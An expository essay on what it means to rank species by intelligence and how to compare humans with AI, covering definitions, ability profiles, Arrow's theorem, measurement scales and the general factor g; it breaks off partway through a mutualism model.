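# What it means to call one species more intelligent than another, and how to compare humans with AI

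## The claim that humans are the most intelligent species

Intelligence, in the broad sense, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, including new ones, in pursuit of goals. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, biologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists working on artificial intelligence (AI) try to build it into machines. Most people accept without much thought that humans are the most intelligent species on Earth and have been for a very long time. People now often add that AI will soon be more intelligent than humans, or already is.

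Accounts differ on how long humans have been the most intelligent species. bb.lv's *Humans Will No Longer Be the Most Intelligent Beings on Earth* (2025), a news item, gives 300,000 years, the age of *Homo sapiens*. Another common figure is 100,000 years. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), says only that the period began long before recorded history. He thinks it will end within a couple of years and is arguably over already. Pothos and Widdows, in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), call the claim "probably true" when humans are compared with other animals, and point to human culture, technology and science, which no other creature has matched.

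Much of the interest in the claim comes from an argument about power. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, describes the argument that humans prevail over other animals because humans are more cognitively capable, that humans will lose control of the future if something more capable appears, and that AI will be that something. AI Impacts also records the objection that intelligence does not seem to bring power among animals in general. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is hard to say in what sense elephants have prevailed over moths.

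The claim can be true only if it compares definite things, with a person or a group of people on one side and an animal, a species or a machine on the other. There must also be a rule for deciding when one counts as more intelligent than another.

### Whose intelligence

"Humans" can mean the typical individual, and Smith compares AI with humans in this sense. Smith's evidence is that AI systems win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve open problems in mathematics and get top marks in graduate courses, while most people can do none of that. This puts AI ahead of the typical person on those tasks, though Smith grants that people still do some cognitive tasks better.

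The claim can also be about the best individuals. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human Scientists*, reports that the head of the AI company OpenAI compared AI with the best human scientists, a very different standard from Smith's. Defenders of human superiority also use the best individuals as their standard. Pothos and Widdows ask what about human minds made it possible to invent quantum mechanics, but very few humans helped invent it.

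The claim can also be about the species acting together, with everything it has learned and written down. Pothos and Widdows borrow the phrase "community of knowledge" for this, because even simple parts of daily life rest on the work of huge numbers of people, most of it unknown to those who benefit. With cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent, the species easily outdoes any chimpanzee, and also any single human. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay sceptical of the usual ranking, calls language a huge confounding factor in comparisons with animals, and suggests that people who grew up among animals were not obviously much better than animals at solving problems. That evidence is thin, since such cases are rare and such a childhood takes away a great deal besides language, but the confound is real and affects comparisons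 with AI too. Chatbots in some sense contain all of human knowledge, as Pothos and Widdows note, so testing a chatbot against one unaided person compares the written record of the species with a single member of it.

A species might also have an intelligence that its members lack. Pigeons can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away. Pothos and Widdows would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for that, any more than they would call a person intelligent for learning to walk. Nearly every member of the species has the skill, and it is a product of evolution.

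### Ability, performance and range

Observers cannot see intelligence directly, so they infer it from how a subject performs on tests. This inference can be wrong, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, an ordinary person sits inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. The robot gives them an advantage on any problem that requires movement, although their mind is unchanged. In the second, AI system A learned from material that overlaps with an IQ test, and system B did not. A may score higher on the test even if B is better at everything else.

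Abilities also range from specialised ones, which help with one kind of problem, to general ones, which help with many. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) point out in *The evolution of general intelligence* that natural selection can give an animal an excellent memory for where it has stored food without making it cleverer in other ways. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. The claim about humans has to concern general ability. It would be false if it covered every specialised ability, because pigeons and AlphaGo each beat people at something.

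### Four families of definition

Specifying the ordering is harder than specifying the subject, because the ordering depends on what intelligence is. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, 18 of them from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Four families of definitions matter most for comparing species.

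The most familiar kind of definition lists mental abilities. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The statement appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, and a journal reprinted it in 1997 with an account of its origins. Gottfredson, a psychologist, had invited 131 academics to sign it. Of the 100 who answered in time, 52 signed and 48 declined, but only seven of those who declined said it did not represent the mainstream. Four rejected the idea of general intelligence. The statement also suggested that genes might explain part of the average IQ difference between racial groups, a view that mainstream science now rejects. Burkart and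 colleagues report, however, that its definition of intelligence is broadly accepted.

In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring gave a much shorter definition in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He knew that this was narrow but defended it as the only rigorous place to start. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on another, so Boring inferred that performance on every test depends on a common factor and on special abilities, which cancel out when a tester adds up many scores. He compared intelligence to power, and a special ability to a machine that puts the power to a particular use. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, which didn't puzzle Boring because they had the knowledge and skill and had probably taken longer to acquire them.

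Boring wrote that a maze or puzzle-box counts as a test of animal intelligence only once someone has shown that performance on it correlates with the common factor. On that view, the claim that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees is neither true nor false yet.

Researchers who study animals need a definition of intelligence that does not depend on language or written tests. Burkart and colleagues define it as an individual's ability to gain new knowledge from interacting with its physical or social surroundings, to use that knowledge in both familiar and unfamiliar settings, and to solve new problems. Flexibility is central to this definition, so these researchers regard behaviour that looks clever but cannot change when circumstances do as an inherited routine.

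Finally, some definitions are based on success. Legg and Hutter's own definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, so this definition covers people, wasps and software. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns it into a mathematical measure.

Legg and Hutter arrived at their definition by looking for features that recur in the definitions they collected. They found three: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They accept that no definition is objectively correct, but hold that many of them, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing.

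The definitions agree only loosely. The word "goal" appears in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers but in none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups. Of the latter, 14 mention learning or acquiring knowledge. Legg and Hutter reply that learning is implicit in their definition, since an agent needs it to succeed in many environments. This is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but less clear for one that evolution or training has already given most of what it needs. Some definitions also contradict each other. The psychologist Anne Anastasi describes intelligence as a composite of several functions and not a unitary ability, while Arthur Jensen describes it as a general factor in every type of performance.

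### How to judge a definition

Chen borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who asked whether a definition of a vague everyday word is satisfactory, because he thought it pointless to ask whether it is right or wrong. His criteria were agreement with ordinary use, exactness, usefulness in science (which he called "fruitfulness") and, much less important than the others, simplicity. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a subject takes to run 100 metres. That definition would be exact, simple and easy to measure, but it would have nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.

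Boring's definition is exact, at least while everyone takes the same tests. Gottfredson's is not, because it uses forms of "broad", "deep" and "complex", which are among the words Chen warns against relying on in definitions. The animal researchers' definition depends on the word "new". Experimenters can manage this for a laboratory animal because they control its history, but it is very hard to establish what is new to an AI system that has trained on an enormous amount of text.

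Ranking the definitions by how well they fit ordinary use nearly reverses the order. Gottfredson's list is close to what people mean by intelligence. Boring's definition excludes cats, dogs, infants and anyone who cannot read the test. According to Chen, definitions based on success in many environments include too much, because some viruses infect several host species and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, yet few people would call either intelligent. The flexibility definition fits ordinary use rather well, since it includes animals but requires the individual to learn something.

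How useful a definition of intelligence is depends on who is being compared. Boring's definition is useful for comparing people, because IQ scores predict school results and job performance. Chen doubts that a machine's high score carries over to the world outside the test, because developers can train a system on the types of question the test contains. Success in many environments is a more natural standard for comparing species and machines, but nobody can list all environments, and any real test uses a sample that somebody chose. Chen proposes that intelligence is the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". This is more specific about how an agent succeeds, but someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit to a human, a crow or a program.

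The criterion of ordinary use can be applied too strictly. Chen marks down another definition, intelligence as efficiency in learning, partly because it would place humans far below AI, contrary to the prevailing view. But if a definition must agree with the prevailing view about who is more intelligent, it can't be used to test that view. Carnap's own example suggests a looser reading of the criterion. The everyday word "fish" once included whales and dolphins, but zoologists found a narrower concept more useful, and whales no longer counted as fish. Likewise, a definition of intelligence should fit most ordinary cases, but it need not preserve the prevailing view about who is most intelligent.

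### The digging wasp

A female digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and drags it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches while the wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance and went in again without it, and she did this forty times in a row. Burkart and colleagues cite a similar observation, of wasps that must restart their whole routine when something interrupts them, as an example of behaviour that seems reasoned but is not.

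This wasp therefore fails the flexibility definition. Boring's definition gives her no score, because nobody has shown that moving crickets measures the common factor. She does well if intelligence is judged by success at her goals, though only in a narrow range of environments. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* reports that digger wasps keep track of up to nine burrows and make errors in only 1.5% of food deliveries. She partly meets Gottfredson's list, with good memory and perhaps something like planning, but no sign of abstract thought.

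The wasps' behaviour is also less rigid than the story suggests. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original experiments and found that when Fabre tried the trick on another colony, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a wasp break the routine after four repeats on one day and seven on another. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, who left out the Peckhams' result although one of his listed references described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Burkart and colleagues took their example from a later book of his. The repetition may have a purpose, since some wasps use the visit to turn round, and prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can jam in the nest.

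In the largest test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons. So even if flexibility is the standard, whether the species meets it depends on which wasps are taken to represent the species. The best individuals meet it, but it is hard to tell from Brockmann's figures what a typical wasp does.

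## Ranking minds that differ in many abilities

Digger wasps have an excellent memory for their burrows, yet some of them cannot break out of a simple routine. Most minds have similarly uneven abilities, so a fair description of a mind is an ability profile, a list of its levels on many separate abilities. Comparing two minds means comparing their profiles. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one, and it then ranks higher regardless of which abilities matter more. If each mind is better than the other on some ability, ranking them requires deciding how much each ability matters.

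In a complete ranking, for any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent. A partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked. Both are transitive, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Dominance gives only a partial ranking, whereas people who speak of a single scale of intelligence assume a complete one.

### Three invented minds

Suppose a person (P), a machine (M) and a newt (N) take tests of reasoning, navigation and memory, each scored out of 100. The scores are fictional.

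| | Reasoning | Navigation | Memory | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Geometric mean, weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 71.5 |
| M | 95 | 20 | 90 | 68.3 | 78.5 | 68.4 |
| N | 10 | 60 | 5 | 25 | 18.5 | 11.6 |

With equal weights, P beats M by 70 to 68.3. If reasoning counts for 50% of the total, navigation for 20% and memory for 30%, M wins by 78.5 to 72. A much smaller change from equal weights would also put M ahead. If reasoning and memory still have the same weight, M overtakes P once navigation's weight drops from 33% to below about 31%.

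Changing the type of average can also reverse the result. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. Low scores pull it down much further than they pull down an ordinary average, and a single zero makes it zero. With the same weights that put M ahead, P now leads by about 71.5 to 68.4. Whether to use this mean depends on how far a great strength should make up for a great weakness, and more testing of P and M would not settle that.

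P ranks above N under every choice of weights, because P dominates N. M does not dominate N, because N is the better navigator, but N beats M on an ordinary weighted average only if navigation gets more than 68% of the total weight. The order of P and M depends on the weights chosen.

Leaving an ability off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If the tests had included finding a home pond in the dark, N might have beaten P at it, and then P would not dominate N.

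### What the scores have to mean

These averages treat scores as quantities, which they may not be. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) describes the usual types of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also lets us compare the sizes of gaps, but its unit and zero point are arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

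If the navigation scores are only ordinal, only their order matters, so 70, 60 and 20 could be replaced with 70, 68 and 66. M would then beat P under equal weights, by 83.7 to 70. Interval scales don't solve the problem if each test has its own arbitrary unit. Halving everyone's navigation score then only changes the unit, like switching temperature scales, but it puts M ahead by 65 to 58.3.

A geometric mean avoids the problem with units but requires a true zero. Adding 100 to everyone's navigation score changes nothing that matters on an interval scale, yet it turns P's win on the geometric mean into a loss, by 97.9 to 85.3. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each test, so P still beats N on every test under any rescaling that keeps that order.

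### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences into one ranking can meet a short list of plausible conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", with dimensions in place of voters. For intelligence, the conditions on a rule are these:

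- It uses only the order of the subjects on each ability.
- It produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- It works for every possible combination of scores.
- If A is better than B on every ability, A ranks above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on their own scores, not on anyone else's.
- No single ability always decides the result.

With three or more subjects and a finite number of abilities, no rule meets all six conditions. If all six applied to the word "intelligent", nobody could be more intelligent than anyone else overall, only in particular respects. People use such words in an overall sense without much trouble, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible and look for a condition to give up.

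One requirement that might be relaxed is that the rule work for every combination of scores. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that very high verbal ability is unlikely to go with very poor spatial reasoning, so a rule for "intelligent" might safely ignore that case. That assumption is reasonable for people but risky for machines. Weaker versions of the requirement also lead to impossibility results.

Giving up transitivity would allow majority rule, under which the subject who wins on more abilities is more intelligent. But majority rule can produce cycles. If N had scored 98 in reasoning instead of 10, N would beat M on two tests, M would beat P on two, and P would beat N on two. Giving up completeness would allow a ranking by dominance alone, which produces no cycles but leaves P and M unranked. Each rule is provably the only one that meets a certain set of conditions, but both sets require treating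 all the abilities equally, and abilities, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment.

The other option is to let the rule use more than the order of the minds on each ability. It can then take a weighted average if the abilities are measured on interval scales with comparable units, or a weighted geometric mean if they are measured on ratio scales without negative values. But both methods allow infinitely many weightings, and the meaning of "intelligent" doesn't determine which one to use.

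D'Ambrosio and Hedden therefore suggest that such comparisons are often vague. On their account, a comparison is determinately true if it holds under every admissible way of combining the dimensions, determinately false if it holds under none, and otherwise neither. If the admissible rules are weighted averages and geometric means of these three scores, "P is more intelligent than N" is determinately true. "M is more intelligent than P" is neither determinately true nor determinately false, and it has the blurred boundary typical of vague claims. If M's navigation score rises one point at a time, M overtakes P just above 25 under equal weights, but has to pass 64 if navigation counts for 80% and the other abilities for 10% each. At 70, M dominates P, and the choice of weights no longer matters.

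The linguist Galit Sassoon proposed a simpler account of "intelligent", which counts the dimensions on which a subject reaches some threshold. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this can ignore clear differences. If the threshold is 50, P and someone who scores 99 on every test both pass all three, so they would count as equally intelligent.

Real abilities may also have different types of scale. The number of items a subject remembers has a true zero, while scores on a reasoning test may only rank the subjects. Hedden and Nebel explain that combining such scales seems to require either discarding information from the richer one or inventing information for the poorer one. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya appears to rule out any acceptable method of combining them. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem rests on too restrictive a view of measurement, but they do not defend a particular method of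 their own.

### Whether mental attributes are quantities

Averages escape Arrow's result only if the scores carry more information than a ranking. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that nobody has shown that they do. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he separated the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the practical task of finding a way to measure it. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he accuses psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, of skipping the scientific task and hiding the omission. Many psychologists adopted a 1946 definition of measurement as any assignment of numerals according to rules, under which almost any test counts as measurement.

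A quantity differs from an order in that its levels add up. A length of five metres, for example, consists of a length of two metres and another of three. Psychologists have some idea why one problem is harder than another, but, as Michell points out, no theory explains what would make one problem demand exactly twice as much ability as another.

Defenders of psychometrics point to item response models, which estimate ability from the probability of a correct answer. In the simplest, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, this probability depends only on the difference between the person's ability *a* and the difficulty *d* of the question:

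probability of a correct answer = e^(a − d) / (1 + e^(a − d))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and someone one unit higher has a 73% chance, so gaps between people seem to have a definite meaning. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why psychometrics is not pathological*, argue that Michell's criticisms are largely irrelevant to these models, which use probabilities because they must account for measurement error. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models.

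In his 2008 paper, Michell also objects to the models. If testers could remove all error, people would always solve the problems within their ability and never solve any beyond it. The results would then only rank people. More precise observation would make the apparent quantity disappear, which suggests that it came from the error. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze and finds them gone when the haze clears.

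For better evidence, he says, researchers should compare a more able person's chance of solving a harder problem with a less able person's chance of solving an easier one, because ranking the people and the problems alone does not predict which chance is greater. They could then check whether many such comparisons together fit an additive structure. This would still be second best to a psychological theory that predicted the structure in advance.

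In 2008 Michell thought the question was open. By 2012, according to *Psychology as a natural science*, he thought it most plausible that such attributes are only ordinal. If so, the averages in the table mean very little, but P still dominates N. Graphs of AI intelligence rising exponentially would mean little too, since anyone could relabel an ordinal scale to turn the curve into a straight line.

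### The argument against a single scale

Some critics deny that species can even be ranked by intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly challenges people who believe in a single scale of intelligence to rank eight animals on it, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. He says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than humans at other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A commentator in The New Atlantis agreed, and said it is also meaningless to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent.

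Kelly also holds that human minds are not general-purpose, a view the AI researcher Yann LeCun shares. Kelly predicts that no machine will ever do everything better than people, because every design trades some strengths for others. The trade-off may well be real, but it doesn't support the prediction, because a general machine could be worse than each specialised machine at that machine's task and still be better than people at every task.

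Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case. They are philosophers, and their target is the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings fall at least roughly into one order. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
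2. A being can be very good at achieving one type of goal in one type of environment and very bad at achieving another type elsewhere.
3. The number of types of goal and environment is very large.
4. There is no uniquely correct way to divide them into types or to weight the types against each other.
5. Any single score for overall intelligence is therefore arbitrary. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give a very different result.

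The definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, so people who believe in a universal measure of intelligence have little reason to object to it. Abilities are also clearly uneven. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea or interstellar space.

The argument goes too far when it concludes that every ranking is arbitrary because there is no correct weighting. That conclusion holds for P and M, but every weighting puts P and N in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel more or less grant this when they write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans on almost any plausible metric. Their argument gets stronger as the list of tasks gets longer, because almost any animal will beat humans at something, so strict dominance becomes rare.

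How much the weights matter depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If minds that were good at one thing were nearly always good at the rest, most weightings would give similar rankings. Human test scores do tend to be correlated, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a general factor called *g*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that this is evidence about one species at best.

They expect AI to have a different pattern of abilities. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles typical human intelligence, in its behaviour or inner workings, and "strange" to the degree that it does not. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest that humans have encountered so far. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, even within one field. For example, an image classifier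 might perform well overall and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such a mistake to an optical illusion, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The mistake might seem to show that the system is far below humans if intelligence lay on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are just as cautious about successes, so they don't take a high IQ score to show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

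Their idea develops the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant systems", which exceed humans in some respects and fall short in others. Schneider warns against expecting AI to become just like a human before it becomes superhuman. A system could have M's profile at every stage and never resemble P.

### Clear cases and composite measures

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on a Princeton University blog. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and so is a better centre fielder, however many dimensions the job has. In the same way, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension.

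This is enough to refute the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. But it can't be used to rank a machine that is better than humans at most things and worse at some, and Felten expected machines to be in that position for quite a while.

In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to their book about AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that it may be hard to say who is smarter if one sibling is better at composing music and the other at writing novels. But if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, they think it silly to insist that the two are equal. The second sibling's lead falls short of dominance, but it resembles M's lead over N, which only an extreme weighting reverses. Counting skills is unreliable, however, because anyone can divide one skill into many. Chess might count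 as one skill or as hundreds of openings and endings.

Other fields also use composite measures. Hedden and Nebel list democracy, biodiversity, inequality and welfare. Each has several dimensions, but people still want to know, for example, whether biodiversity is falling overall. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a defender of general intelligence compares it to physical strength, which is one word for several correlated measures.

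These examples show that a concept can be useful without a unique set of weights, but they are less helpful for comparisons between very different things. "Stronger" works well for comparing people, because their grip, arms and legs tend to be strong or weak together. It works poorly for comparing a person with a forklift truck, which can lift a tonne but cannot throw a ball. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could also accept all of these composites, because they allow that people can construct a score for intelligence but deny that it corresponds to one thing in the world.

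### Realism and pluralism

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace many disagreements about AI to this question. They define intelligence realism as the view that one universal computational process makes up intelligence in every system, that scientists can discover it, and that they can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approach it. Intelligence pluralism denies all three claims. It holds that there are many processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

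Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This method suits a desert without landmarks but would work very badly in a forest. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists reply that ants and humans use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists think the human observer has made up this common problem, since ants and humans have different bodies, surroundings and needs.

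The pluralists are right that a method can be good in one place and bad in another. But their reply, taken strictly, would also rule out asking whether an ant or a person gets home more often from the same starting point, which an experimenter could answer by counting. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if a comparison must respect each agent's exact pairing with its environment, an agent is comparable only with itself.

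Oldenburg and colleagues also object that pluralism makes the word "intelligence" uninformative. If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy works in a creature's own environment, then every species that has survived is intelligent. They suggest that pluralists instead study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. This would be an improvement for someone who wants to know about danger. But innovativeness also has many dimensions, so anyone who ranks systems by it must again decide how to weight them.

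The objection does not apply to everyone who rejects a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel tie general intelligence to the range of goals and environments in which a being can succeed, so a species that survives by doing one thing in one place has little general intelligence.

Researchers can also combine parts of the two views. Someone might believe in a universal process but test each ability separately, because no universal measure is practical yet. Many AI benchmarks test law, medicine and mathematics as separate fields and then combine the results into one ranking. Realism does not require that every pair of minds can be ranked. Oldenburg and colleagues note that there could be a best possible way to turn computing resources into performance, even though different systems are best under different limits on time or memory. A realist could therefore accept that P is more intelligent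 than N but that P and M cannot be ranked against each other.

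## The general factor in human test scores

The choice of weights matters less when abilities rise and fall together, as they tend to among people. Someone with a large vocabulary is also likely to be better than average at arithmetic, at repeating a string of digits and at finding the next shape in a pattern. Scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively across individuals, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. The positive manifold is one of the most replicated findings in psychology and the strongest reason for thinking that intelligence is one thing.

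### Spearman's schoolchildren

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's intelligence with how finely they could tell apart sounds, shades and weights. He judged intelligence by common sense as well as schoolwork. To assess common sense at a village school, he asked the two oldest children to rank the others by their sharpness outside lessons. He questioned one right after the other so that they could not agree on their answers.

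At that school the intelligence rankings correlated with the sensory tests at only 0.38 on average. But measurement error lowers correlations, and these measurements were poor. The intelligence rankings correlated with each other at 0.55, and the sensory tests correlated with each other at 0.25. Spearman corrected for this by dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, which gives about 1. He concluded that what the intelligence rankings had in common with each other was exactly what the sensory tests had in common with each other. Dissimilar mental activities correlate, he wrote, because they share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group.

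The correction is fragile because it divides by small and uncertain numbers. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35, the result would have been 0.87. Spearman also found an exception to his law. Two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises lacked, and the corrected correlation in this case was only 0.86.

### How to extract a factor

Suppose three tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that has the largest possible variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1.

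1. The tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each.
2. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 3, from the tests themselves, plus 6 × 0.5, from the correlations between them. That makes 6.
3. Weights of 1/√3 divide this by 3, which leaves 2.
4. The component therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 units, or 67%.

That figure depends partly on the number of tests. If the three tests did not correlate at all, one component would still account for 33% of the variance. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 55%, although those tests are no less closely related than these three.

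Factor analysis proper assumes that each score has one part due to a common factor and another specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Under this assumption, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In this example each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the factor explains 50% of the variance, not 67%.

A single factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations among three tests, so we need a fourth test to check whether one factor is enough. If it is, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4. Tredoux (2025) describes how Spearman checked this equality throughout his tables of correlations. The equality fails when some of the tests share something besides that factor, as the Latin exercises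 did.

The positive manifold is the pattern of positive correlations between test scores among individuals of one species, and the statistical factor that summarises it is called *g*. If all the tests in a set correlate positively, they always have a first component to which every test contributes positively. Finding that component is therefore no further evidence that a single capacity produces the scores.

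### What g explains and predicts

Burkart and colleagues report that *g* typically explains around 40% of the variance in human test scores. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give a range of 40–60%. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports that *g* explained 38.9% of the variance across four tests of memory, speed and attention in 76,783 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Versions of *g* from partly different sets of tests correlated with the original at 0.8 or more, so people's rankings did not depend much on which tests the researchers chose.

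The general factor leaves much of the variance in test scores unexplained, including much of the genetic variance. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* attributes 46.8% of the genetic variance in 12 tests to a general factor and slightly more than half to influences specific to individual tests.

*g* nevertheless predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health and lifespan. Burkart and colleagues report that it predicts such outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own. A summary of correlations might have had no practical use, so its predictive power is a reason to take *g* seriously, though it does not establish what *g* is.

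Most psychologists now describe the leftover variance with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which combines the work of three psychologists, including John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets. The model has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, which are close to individual tests. These group into broad abilities, such as fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems by reasoning, and crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and experience. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, and *g* is at the top. The CHC model is a compromise between the view that there is one intelligence and the view that there are many. Conway and colleagues accept that it describes the correlations very well, but object to calling it a theory because it does not describe what happens in anyone's mind.

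### Four explanations of the same correlations

*g* might cause the scores or merely summarise them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indices. Several thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises the performance of many companies but does not cause it.

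The oldest explanation of *g* is that people have more or less of a single capacity that every test draws on. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory and the functioning of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Van der Maas and colleagues object that after a century of research, scientists have not agreed on any candidate.

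Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations do not require a single capacity. He supposed that the mind has a great many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Imagine 1,000 elements, and suppose that people vary equally and independently in each. One test adds up a random 500 of them, and another test adds up its own random 500. About 250 will be in both. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 500 × 500, which is 250/500, or 0.5. More generally, if two tests draw on fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *N* elements,

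correlation ≈ *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

Three such tests reproduce the worked case, including the component that accounts for 67% of the variance. Yet no element has to be in every test. With ten tests, only about one of the 1,000 elements would be in all of them.

Tredoux, who defends Spearman, replies that hard problems need organised steps and not just more elements. This objection is fair, because Thomson never said what the elements were or how they work together. Tredoux also argues that Thomson has only cut general ability into pieces, since each element can contribute to any test. This is less convincing, because the elements vary independently. Two people with the same total can therefore have very different minds, which could not happen if people differed in only one capacity.

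On the third explanation, mutualism, abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Han van der Maas and his collaborators proposed this in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), with an equation from ecology:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*/*Kᵢ*

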